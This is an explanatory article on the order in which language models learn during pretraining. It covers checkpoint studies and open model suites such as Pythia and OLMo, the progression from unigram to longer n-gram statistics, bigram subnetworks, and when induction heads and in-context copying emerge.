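# The order in which language models acquire statistics and skills during pretraining

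## What does it mean for a language model to learn things in an order?

A language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust the model using hundreds of billions or trillions of words. The model acquires some abilities before others. Researchers who save and test copies of a model during pretraining find that the earliest copies reproduce little more than how common each word is. Copying, grammar, factual knowledge and arithmetic appear later, in an order that is partly the same across models. Researchers disagree about the cause. Models may learn simple patterns first because training finds simple solutions first, or because simple patterns are so common in ordinary text.

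### Tokens, loss and training steps

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. For Amber, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, used a list of 32,000 tokens. Given the words "The cat sat on the", such a model outputs 32,000 probabilities that add up to one, and training compares them with the token that really came next. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average surprise at the true token:

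loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(true token | the tokens before it)

The sum runs over N tokens of text. The loss is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. If the model gives the true token a probability of one quarter, the loss on that token is 2 bits. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has a loss of about 15 bits (10.4 nats), and training lowers it from there.

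A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training changes. For each batch of text, gradient descent calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. Each update is called a training step. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, usually rises over the first few thousand steps and then falls.

Training progress is easier to compare across models in tokens than in steps, because batch sizes differ. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) used 2,097,152 tokens per step for all its models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) used twice as many for its 7-billion-parameter model and four times as many for its 13-billion-parameter model. After 1,000 steps, a model has therefore seen about 2.1, 4.2 or 8.4 billion tokens, depending on which of these batch sizes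 it was trained with.

Most models in this field are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and each head has its own learned rule for which positions matter. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it.

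An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens, and n-gram statistics record how often each sequence occurs. In "the cat sat on the mat", the unigram probability of the last word is the share of all words in the training text that are "mat". Its bigram probability is the share of occurrences of "the" that have "mat" as the next word, and its trigram probability is the same share for "on the". Anyone with the corpus can calculate these probabilities by counting, without a neural network, so they are a convenient reference for measuring what a network has learned. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the word probabilities of more than 1,400 saved models with n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5, counted in the text on which each model had trained.

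### How a checkpoint study works

The loss alone can't establish the order in which a model learns skills, because it averages over every token. A skill that matters for one token in ten thousand can appear while the loss barely changes. Researchers therefore use copies of the weights saved at known points in training, called checkpoints, and give each one the same test.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which models learn 91 small tasks, each with one correct answer. In 53 of them, the model performs a single operation, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming the capital of Afghanistan. The other 38 chain operations together, as in turning "run" into "RUNNING". They took about 20 checkpoints from each model within its first trillion tokens and scored every task at every checkpoint. A task's learning curve plots accuracy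 against the number of tokens seen. Under their acquisition criterion, a model learned a task at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a threshold, which was a fixed score or, in a second version, a fixed share of the model's own best score. They then sorted the tasks by when they were learned.

To compare the orders from two models they used Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties it is

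ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's two ranks. Suppose one model acquires four skills in the order A, B, C, D and another in the order A, B, D, C. Two of the skills are off by one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and a full reversal gives −1. The measure ignores how far apart in training two skills lie, which is convenient when one model learns everything faster than another, but it also means that a swap between near-simultaneous skills costs as much as a swap between skills with a hundred billion tokens between them.

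The study dates a skill by when it becomes visible on a particular test, so the test's length and format can distort the ranking. Basic arithmetic has only 10 questions and copying has 20, while capitals has 184. One lucky answer on a ten-question test raises the score by ten percentage points, so a rule that uses the first checkpoint to cross a threshold will tend to date noisy tasks too early. Liu, Sun and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which a score had to hold for three checkpoints in a row. Their tasks also rely on examples in the prompt, so a checkpoint that cannot yet use such examples will fail even if its weights already hold the relevant knowledge.

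Learning curves do not always rise. When Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested the language model Amber throughout training, its scores on two common benchmarks climbed steadily. Its score on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, fell before it rose, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, seemed to decline.

A single checkpoint can mislead, so a bump at one point on a learning curve is weak evidence. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether practice on an artificial bracket language before ordinary text improves a model's grammar. In one configuration, the checkpoint at step 10,000 showed a gain of 2.93 points, but the six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000 averaged a loss of 0.28 points, and only two of them showed a gain. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) traced a spike in one model's prediction error to a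 single released file, the Pythia-1B checkpoint at step 116,000. Swapping in the next checkpoint's output weights removed the spike, and the smaller Pythia-160M did not have it.

### The open model suites

Few developers publish anything beyond the final weights, so most of what researchers know about the order of learning comes from a handful of open projects.

Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is the oldest suite still in wide use. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order, so differences between the small and large models cannot come from the text. They released 154 checkpoints of each model, compared with 30 for the next best suite they considered. But one run per size does not show how much of any result is due to chance. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five small sizes,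 varying both the starting weights and the order of the data. Two of the resulting fifty runs had abnormal final accuracy, and the same two had sudden spikes in the loss.

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) publishes the OLMo models, which are larger and train on far more text. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every intermediate checkpoint of the latest generation. LLM360, a project with similar aims, released Amber and the code-oriented CrystalCoder. It later released a 65-billion-parameter model, which *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes as the first fully open model of its size.

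| Suite | Parameters | Training tokens | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B, eight sizes | 300B | 154 per model: steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 2.1B tokens |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M, five sizes, ten runs each | 300B per run | As in Pythia |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | About 4T to 6.6T | Nominally every 1,000 steps or closer (2.1B to 8.4B tokens) |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.9T and 5.5T, before later stages | All released; 1,000 steps is 4.2B tokens (7B) or 8.4B (32B) |
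| Amber | 6.7B | 1.26T | 360, about 3.5B tokens apart |
| CrystalCoder | 6.7B | 1.4T | 143, about 10B tokens apart |

### What the spacing can resolve

A study can date an event only to the interval between two checkpoints, and many events happen early in training. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work which found that induction heads form near 2.5 billion tokens and that several other internal mechanisms appear in Pythia between 2 and 10 billion tokens. Michaelov and colleagues found that predictions begin to track the similarity in meaning between a word and its context after the first 10 to 100 steps, which is 21 to 210 million tokens in Pythia.

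Liu, Sun and colleagues report that their checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart. Twenty checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart, so some of the gaps are probably wider. With this spacing, everything in the previous paragraph happens before the first checkpoint after initialisation. Any skills that a model acquires in that interval get the same date, so the study can't be used to order events in the first few billion tokens, though it provides plenty of evidence on questions such as whether translation precedes multi-step arithmetic.

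The usual remedy is to save checkpoints often early in training and rarely later. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) used checkpoints at steps 100, 350 and 1,250 and then at widening intervals up to 30,800, on the grounds that behaviour changes fastest early and that storing every step would cost too much. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens, each after roughly two and a half times as much text as the one before. This covers the whole run with few checkpoints, but the last two are more than 2 trillion tokens apart.

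Researchers are also limited to the checkpoints that were saved. In its *OLMo* repository, AI2 advertises a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps, but the early checkpoints from the 1-billion-parameter run seem to have been farther apart. AI2 later reran the first 37,000 steps, or about 78 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. According to AI2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, the checkpoints common to both runs are 21 billion tokens apart. The rerun starts from the same initial weights, but it is not an exact copy because large-scale training is not fully deterministic.

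### Why a random order of data makes the sequence informative

A child learns addition before fractions partly because a teacher puts addition first, but pretraining data normally isn't ordered this way. The developers of Amber, for example, pooled and shuffled all their sources, then cut the result into 360 equal parts. Apart from sampling noise, every batch therefore contained the same proportions of code, encyclopedia articles and web pages. If a model trained on data shuffled like this can do two-step sums after 200 billion tokens but could not after 50 billion, the model must have changed, because arithmetic appeared in the data at the same rate throughout. It had seen enough examples, or its weights had reached a state in which it could use them.

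Liu, Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mishra, Poesia and Goodman in which mathematical skills emerged in an order that correlated with the human school curriculum. The sequence needs an explanation because the training data came in random order.

The argument has limits. It applies to the distribution of the text, not to individual items. A fact that occurs ten times in a trillion tokens is absent from nearly every batch, and the model cannot learn it until it first appears, which happens at a random point in training. The learning rate also changes on a schedule, so the training procedure varies even if the data distribution stays constant.

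Some developers change the data mixture during training. The OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models finish with shorter stages on selected data that contains more mathematics, so the argument holds only for their first stage. CrystalCoder trains on general text alone for 345 billion tokens, and then its developers add large amounts of code. Liu, Sun and colleagues studied the first trillion tokens, which include that switch, so for this one model part of the observed order could reflect the added code.

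### Four explanations, and why they are hard to separate

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why one thing comes before another:

- Strength in the data: patterns that account for more of the correlation in the text produce a larger gradient, so training fits them sooner.
- Frequency: a model learns first whatever it meets most often.
- Complexity: training finds simple patterns before complex ones, even when both are equally common, where "simple" has a definition that does not depend on what networks happen to learn first.
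- Prerequisites: some skills cannot be learned, or can only be learned slowly, until the model has others on which they build.

In natural text, these four explanations mostly make the same prediction. A longer n-gram can never be more frequent than the shorter ones inside it, because every occurrence of "on the mat" contains "the mat", which contains "mat". The longer n-gram is also more complex on any reasonable definition, and it arguably has the shorter ones as prerequisites. So at least three of the four explanations predict that a model will learn unigrams before bigrams.

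The same holds for less mechanical skills. A verb's "-ing" form presumably appears less often in capitals than in lower case. Producing it in capitals also takes two operations, adding "-ing" and capitalising, and each is a skill in its own right. If a model produces "RUNNING" later than "running", that alone does not show whether the delay comes from prerequisites or from frequency.

Statistical controls help only up to a point because the measures overlap. In Michaelov and colleagues' data, one measure of how close a word's meaning is to its context had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.69 with the word's frequency. The correlation fell to about 0.35 when the word representations were built from Wikipedia instead of a general web crawl. So how much meaning appears to matter, relative to frequency, depends partly on the corpus used to measure meaning.

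Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the possibility that training does not favour simplicity. It might instead favour whatever occurs disproportionately often, and simple patterns might happen to be common, either in the world or because of how people collect data about it. Liu, Sun and colleagues object that "simplicity" is often underspecified, and that definitions made for mathematical functions do not show how complex a task like translation is.

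To tell the explanations apart, researchers need cases where they make different predictions, such as a common but complicated construction compared with a rare pattern that is easy to state. Such cases exist in natural text but take effort to find. Researchers can instead use artificial data, which lets them set frequency and complexity separately but differs somewhat from real language.

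## Do models learn word frequencies first, then word pairs, then longer sequences?

Broadly, they do. Early in pretraining, a language model's predictions come to resemble those of a unigram model, which uses only how common each token is. They then move towards the predictions of bigram models and, more loosely, longer n-gram models, while matching those of the shorter n-gram models less closely. Researchers have found this progression in transformers and several other kinds of network. It is less clear why it happens, or how much of the early statistics a model keeps.

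### A two-letter example

Take a text that contains only the letters A and B. B follows A with probability 0.9, and A follows B with probability 0.45. In the long run, one third of the letters are A and two thirds are B.

A uniform predictor gives each letter a probability of one half, and its loss is 1 bit per letter. A unigram predictor always gives A a probability of one third and B two thirds, which lowers the loss to 0.918 bits. A bigram predictor uses the previous letter, and its loss is 0.469 bits after an A and 0.993 bits after a B. The average is 0.818 bits because B is twice as common as A. No predictor can do better, since each letter depends only on the one before it.

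A learner could descend through these three levels, but the numbers don't imply that it must stop at the middle one. The second drop (0.100 bits) is slightly larger than the first (0.082 bits).

Now shuffle the letters, so that their frequencies stay the same but their order carries no information:

| Predictor | Loss on the original text | Loss on the shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 bit | 1 bit |
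| Unigram | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Bigram | 0.818 | 1.042 |

On the shuffled text, the bigram predictor is worse than uniform guessing, because it almost always predicts a B after an A, but the next letter is often another A. A learner that moves from unigram to bigram predictions therefore improves on the real text and gets worse on the shuffled text. Researchers have looked for this shift by comparing a model's predictions with n-gram probabilities and by testing the model on artificial text that has only low-order structure.

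### Comparing predictions with counts

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, measured how far each checkpoint's predictions were from unigram and bigram predictions. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log₂ (p(w)/q(w))

Here p is the n-gram distribution, q is the model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is how much higher the model's loss would be than p's, in bits per token, if the text followed p. In the two-letter text, the unigram predictor's average divergence from the bigram predictor is 0.100 bits, which is the difference between their losses.

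They trained four networks with 37 to 109 million parameters. Two were transformers: GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in a hidden token from the words on both sides. The other two were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. In all four, the predictions moved closer to the unigram distribution and then away from it. They came closest to the bigram distribution later, then moved away from that too.

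These models moved toward the unigram distribution early in training, then away from it while their loss kept falling, so for a time they relied on word frequency more than good prediction requires. The early move alone would be weak evidence of this, because word frequencies help predict the next word, and any model that improves on random guessing is likely to move closer to them. For example, the LSTM became worse than chance at predicting "lollipop" on the way to the unigram stage, because a word this rare has a lower probability under its true frequency than under a uniform guess.

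Bigrams need a similar check, because a model that matches unigrams perfectly is already closer to the bigram distribution than a random model is. For the models that read left to right, the unigram and bigram distributions diverged by 3.86 bits on average, and most of the initial fall in the models' divergence from bigrams was toward that value. Only the later fall below it is evidence of bigram learning. The transformers showed this later fall too, although their representations of position start out random and give them no built-in preference for adjacent words.

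Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each, saved 222 checkpoints per run, and recorded the models' surprisal (the loss on a single token) for a million held-out tokens. The correlation between the models' surprisal and unigram surprisal peaked near step 1,000, or 33 million training tokens. The correlations with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram surprisal peaked afterwards, in that order.

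The stages are visible in the text these models generate. At step 100, 99.8% of the output tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, the models mostly wrote coherent sentences. The five runs were most alike almost exactly when they matched unigram frequencies, then diverged slightly until they neared the 5-gram stage. This makes sense if there is only one way to match word frequencies but more than one way to generalise beyond word pairs.

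Michaelov and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, with saved models that include designs other than transformers. They trained six Pythia-style transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models on the same text in the same order. Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. The test words came from web sentences that did not occur in the training data. In every type and size of model, the correlations between the model's predictions and n-gram probability peaked in order of increasing n. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two of the newly trained models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across types.

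They also fitted a regression that predicted each model's log-probability for a word from three quantities: the word's unigram probability, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. The weight on unigram probability first rose sharply, while the weight on 5-gram probability stayed at or slightly below zero. Then the unigram weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose, before both levelled off. When the unigram weight peaked, the three quantities together explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the predictions, depending on the model. That share dropped steeply afterwards but stayed above half even in the largest models.

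The agreement across architectures rules out explanations that depend on attention. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may be the decisive factor. BERT's similar path suggests that predicting hidden words is enough. However, every model also learned from natural English text by gradient descent, so the comparisons can't show whether the task, the text or the training method produces the order. The Mamba and RWKV models were also small and saw only about 2 billion tokens.

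Most 5-word sequences in a new sentence are rare or absent in the training text, and for these both groups of researchers use the counts of shorter sequences instead. A "5-gram probability" is therefore often a 3-gram or 2-gram probability, which makes the peaks for n = 4 and n = 5 harder to interpret than those for n = 1 and n = 2.

The order of the phases is also more consistent across models than their timing. Michaelov and colleagues studied models trained on about 0.5 million tokens per step, which generally entered each phase in fewer steps than the Pythia models, trained on about 2 million. The larger batch therefore did not make the phases start earlier. Larger Pythia models went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but of the two GPT-2 sizes, the smaller went through them earlier.

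### Testing models on text with only low-order structure

Researchers first developed the second kind of test for images. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that networks use simple statistics of their data before more complex ones, a tendency they called the distributional simplicity bias. The simplest statistics are averages, such as the average brightness of each pixel in pictures of cats. Covariances, which measure how pairs of pixels vary together, are more complex, and statistics involving three or more pixels at once are more complex still.

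Researchers made artificial copies of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the same network separately on the real set and on each copy, then tested every version on real photographs. One copy kept only the averages and covariances of each class, and its images looked like coloured noise. For about the first 50 training steps, the network trained on it was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs. With two more realistic copies, accuracy matched for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

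Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by taking models trained on real data and testing them on artificial data. For language, they counted unigrams and bigrams in Pythia's training text, and 3-grams and 4-grams in part of it. They then generated sequences of 2,049 tokens by drawing each token at random according to those counts. Bigram text, for example, has realistic word pairs but no other structure. They measured each Pythia checkpoint's loss on 4,096 such sequences. The lowest loss that a predictor with the right counts can reach is 2.89 bits per byte on unigram text and 2.04 on bigram text.

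On both unigram and bigram text, the loss fell steeply to a trough between steps 64 and 256 (134 to 537 million tokens), rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The trough came earlier and was shallower for unigram text than for bigram text. The rise would be expected from the two-letter example, because a model that begins to use longer patterns predicts structure that the artificial text lacks. The loss on 3-gram text only levelled off for a while, and the loss on 4-gram text showed no such rise.

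The second fall in loss is surprising because a model that is getting better at English should not also get better at predicting nonsense text. Belrose and colleagues attribute it to in-context learning, in which a model uses the text it is currently reading to improve its predictions without changing its weights. A capable model may detect after a few hundred tokens that word order no longer matters and adjust its predictions. If so, its loss should be lower late in a sequence than near the start. They checked this in six checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Early in training, the loss was the same at every position. By step 1,000 it declined along the sequence for unigram text, and after step 8,000 it did so for both kinds of text. This supports the explanation, but the evidence is correlational, and six checkpoints are too few to show precisely when the change happened.

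The random starting point had very little effect on these curves. Belrose and colleagues also trained two small models with a much longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, and the curves kept their general shape. The learning-rate schedule therefore probably did not cause the troughs.

In the smaller Pythia models, the loss on artificial text began to rise again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that large models have room to keep their early n-gram statistics while small ones lose them. Michaelov and colleagues found that the predictions of their larger models moved further from unigram and bigram probabilities, which seems to be the opposite result, but they tested on ordinary sentences. The two findings are compatible because a large model can give little weight to raw frequency in normal text and still recover it when the context makes it useful.

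These tests cover only adjacent words. Belrose and colleagues left out skip-grams, pairs with a gap between them such as "the" and "dog" in "the big dog", because they need too much memory. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) trained simplified transformers that can also relate non-adjacent tokens. The number of layers limits how many tokens can interact at once, to 3 with two layers, 9 with four and 33 with six. They used these networks to rewrite a collection of simple stories, trained an ordinary BERT-style model on the original stories, and tested it on the rewritten versions.

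The model's loss on the 3-token version barely changed after step 10,000. On the 9-token version it kept falling until about step 30,000, and on the 33-token version it was still falling at step 100,000. A small GPT-style model showed the same pattern, and its loss on low-order text levelled off within 500 steps. These results extend the progression beyond adjacent words, although Rende and colleagues could not rule out leftover correlations in the rewritten stories. The BERT-style model's curves for the different versions also overlapped until about step 6,000, so the evidence is more about when each kind of learning ends than when it begins.

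### Why low orders might come first

The image results concern averages and covariances, and the language results concern n-grams. Belrose and colleagues proved that the two kinds of statistics are equivalent. Averages and covariances are moments, which are averages of products of a data point's components. The order of a moment is the number of components in the product.

To treat text in this way, write each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. This is called one-hot encoding. If the vocabulary is just "apple" and "pear", the text "apple apple pear" becomes

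(1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1)

where the first two numbers stand for the first token, and so on. The second number is 1 only if the first token is "pear", so its average over many texts is the probability that a text begins with "pear". The product of the second and fifth numbers is 1 only if the first token is "pear" and the third is "apple", so the average of that product is the probability of both together. In general, the average of a product of k different components is the probability that k particular tokens occur at k particular positions. Every moment is therefore an n-gram statistic, and every n-gram statistic is a moment. Raising a component to a higher power changes nothing, because it is always 0 or 1.

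A second theorem extends the result to token representations, the lists of numbers that networks compute with. If two kinds of text have the same n-gram statistics up to order k, their token representations have the same moments up to order k. In both theorems, "n-gram" includes sequences with gaps, so the bigram tests on Pythia check only a small share of the second-order statistics.

Belrose and colleagues then give an argument for why low orders should matter first. They write the average loss as a Taylor series around the average input μ:

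E[L(x)] = Σ (∂^α L)(μ) / α! × E[(x − μ)^α]

Each value of α corresponds to one product of input components. The last factor is the moment for that product around the mean, and the derivative describes how strongly the network's loss depends on that moment. The factorial α! tends to grow with the moment's order.

Before training, the high-order terms should be small. All inputs lie between 0 and 1, so multiplying more of them together gives a smaller average. There are also more high-order moments, but if the components are independent, these two effects roughly cancel, and the factorials make the high-order terms small. During training, the derivatives align with the moments of the data, and the terms grow. Belrose and colleagues suppose that the second-order term becomes important first, then the third-order term, and so on. They add that the low-order terms account for most of the loss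 at the start, so gradient descent may reduce them first.

The first half of this argument requires the derivatives of an untrained network to be moderate in size and the loss to be smooth enough for the series to converge. Networks with ReLU, a common component with a kink at zero, do not strictly meet the smoothness condition, though smooth functions can approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely. The second half is only heuristic, since nothing in the series proves that the terms grow in order during training. One-hot text also violates the independence condition, because exactly one component in each position must be 1.

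The argument doesn't separate complexity from frequency either. For one-hot text, a product having a smaller average than its factors just means that a word pair is never more common than either of its words. The factorials favour low orders whatever the frequencies are, but the moments shrink because longer combinations are less frequent. So even if the argument is right, it leaves open the possibility Biderman and colleagues raise, that training favours common patterns rather than simple ones.

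Refinetti and colleagues gave a firmer derivation for a very small network, a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two classes of points. Its weights first follow the difference between the class averages, then adjust for the covariances, and finally respond to fourth-order statistics. The boundary between the classes remains a straight line throughout, but the statistics that determine where the line goes become more complex.

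They doubt that the same reasoning carries over to large networks, because it relies on a series in the weights rather than the inputs. That series becomes inaccurate early in training, when a network learns its own features. Yet their image networks continued to match the artificial copies long after that point, so the bias seems to hold more generally than the available proofs show.

### How much of the bigram stage remains

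A model whose predictions match bigram probabilities presumably computes a compressed approximation of them rather than storing a full table of word pairs. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, such a table would have 2.5 billion entries, more than twice the number of parameters in Pythia-1B. A weaker match later in training does not show that the model has lost the bigram statistics, because it may still compute them and then correct the result using the rest of the context.

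In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) froze the weights of trained Pythia and GPT-2 models and searched for a small subset that produces bigram predictions when all the other weights, apart from the token representations and some scaling factors, are set to zero. The search rewards a close match with the bigram distribution and penalises every weight it keeps.

In all the models, which had up to 1 billion parameters, the surprisals of the best subnetworks had correlations above 0.95 with bigram surprisals. About 10 million weights were enough, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights gave a correlation of 0.959, while the full model's correlation was only 0.632. The largest share of these weights was in the first layer's MLP, which processes each position separately and is therefore a plausible place for a calculation that depends only on the current token.

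Chang and Bergen searched earlier checkpoints for subnetworks that reproduce bigram predictions, and found that these subnetworks match bigrams best more than 2,000 steps after the full model does. In Pythia-1B the peak was around step 4,000, or 8.4 billion tokens. The model therefore keeps improving its bigram statistics after its own predictions have begun to move away from them, so a study that dates bigram learning by the full model's predictions will place its end too early. After the peak, the statistics become harder to extract. A subnetwork of 500,000 weights reached a bigram correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model partly reuses these weights for more refined predictions.

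This kind of search can find structure that did not come from training. Chang and Bergen also found subnetworks with high bigram correlations in models with random weights, particularly after they inserted a trained model's token representations. Removing the subnetwork gives better evidence. Without it, a trained model only repeated a single frequent token, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

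Models do lose some of their early predictions. Chang, Tu and Bergen found that models were more likely to get worse at predicting a token during training if its 5-gram probability was low. They looked at 122 cases in which the token was very unlikely in its context but seemed to be among the earliest learned. In 89% of these, the model predicted the token best within the first 1,000 steps, and the token's surprisal later rose by more than 2.5 bits. The apparent early learning reflected the unigram stage, and the model never learned to predict those tokens well.

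Raw word frequency also still affects fully trained models. In regressions by Michaelov and colleagues, unigram probability kept a positive weight to the end of training, even when the researchers controlled for 5-gram probability. The models still gave common words more probability than the preceding four words justified, and small models did this more than large ones.

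## When do models start copying patterns from their own context?

Most models start copying patterns from their context within the first few billion tokens of pretraining, and the change is abrupt. In the smaller Pythia models, it happens between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens. The n-gram statistics in the previous section describe the training text as a whole and are stored in the model's weights, but a copied pattern may exist only in the current context. If a story introduces a character called "Orla Quibb", a model that can copy will predict "Quibb" the next time "Orla" appears, even if the name never occurred in training.

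### How an induction head works

Researchers write this pattern as "A B ... A", where the expected next token is B. A transformer completes it with two attention heads in different layers:

1. At B's position, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one place back and copies the identity of A into B's list of numbers. That list now records both the token itself and the token before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head in a later layer compares A with the "token before" record at every earlier position. The match is at B, so the head attends there.
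3. The induction head copies the identity of B to the output, which makes B more probable as the next token.

A model needs more than one layer to continue the sequence "A B ... A" with B by matching the earlier A, because the attention between two positions depends only on what those two positions contain. Without a previous-token head in an earlier layer, B's position contains no information about A, so the second A can't be matched to it. This dependence also slows training, because better matching in the later layer barely lowers the loss until some head marks each token with its predecessor.

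The circuit seems to need little beyond the steps above. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied a simplified two-layer transformer on an artificial labelling task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). They proved that training could change only 19 independent quantities in its weights, and found that three of them grew large, one for each step. When they allowed only those three to change, the induction head formed slightly sooner.

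### The first account and its tests of cause

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 nats at first, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the true token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

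They also showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and measured every head's prefix-matching score, the share of its attention that went to the token just after the current token's earlier occurrence. These scores jumped in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. Neither change occurred in models with one layer.

The change made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the model got better at finishing the repeated name "The Dursleys". But it got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

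To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely appear at the same time, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could match against a blend of each token and its predecessor without relying on a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. The researchers also removed heads one at a time from small trained models. In the attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from the induction heads.

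The case is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not run the removal tests on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they describe the evidence there as mainly correlational. They also saved those models only at each doubling of the step count, so the timing of the change is known only to within about a factor of two. They saved the small models much more often, and these changed at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, but that range overlaps with the learning-rate warm-up, which lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens.

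The 50th-to-500th measure is also a weak indicator of how well a model uses context. A two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model end up with about the same score, because the larger one gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a text.

### Dates in Pythia and OLMo

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested five Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. At 1.07 billion tokens, the highest previous-token score among the early heads was already 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the highest induction score was only 0.019. By the next public checkpoint, at 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score had risen to 0.93, and the models' advantage on repeated random text had risen from 0.022 to 9.7 nats. That is close to the 10.8-nat difference between guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens and predicting the right one with certainty.

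The previous-token head also appeared before copying in two generations of OLMo. A first-generation model had the head at 8 billion tokens but did not pass Howe's threshold for copying until 12 billion. An OLMo 2 model had the head at 1 billion tokens but could not copy at all. It could copy by 21 billion tokens, the next checkpoint in Howe's series.

Models seem to form a previous-token head when it helps them predict the data, not simply because it is easy to learn. The evidence comes from Howe's experiments with small transformers on artificial languages. In 30 runs on a language with repeated passages, the head always formed before induction, regularly enough to forecast when induction would appear in a given run. It never formed in ten runs on the same language without repetition. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token directly helps prediction. The head formed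 in all ten runs in which induction was impossible, so having it does not guarantee that induction will follow.

### A date in tokens depends on the training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether one can calculate the date before training starts. They used 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including six from Pythia, and located the point where each model's best prefix-matching score began its steep rise. The fitted equation is

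steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference. The correlation between predicted and observed dates, in tokens, was 0.986, and on models left out of the fit the equation mostly explained 80% to 90% of the variance.

Since the number of tokens is steps × B × C, larger batches and longer sequences have opposite effects on the two clocks:

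| Change | Steps until induction heads form | Tokens until they form |
|---|---|---|
| Double the batch size | 23% fewer | 55% more |
| Double the sequence length | 35% fewer | 30% more |

The number of tokens at which induction appears, such as 2 billion, therefore depends on the training configuration as well as the skill. If another skill depends only on how many tokens the model has seen, a larger batch could make it appear before induction. Skills may respond differently to batch size. The equation predicts that induction takes more steps with smaller batches, but Michaelov and colleagues' small-batch models needed fewer steps than Pythia for the n-gram phases. Those models also differed from Pythia in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

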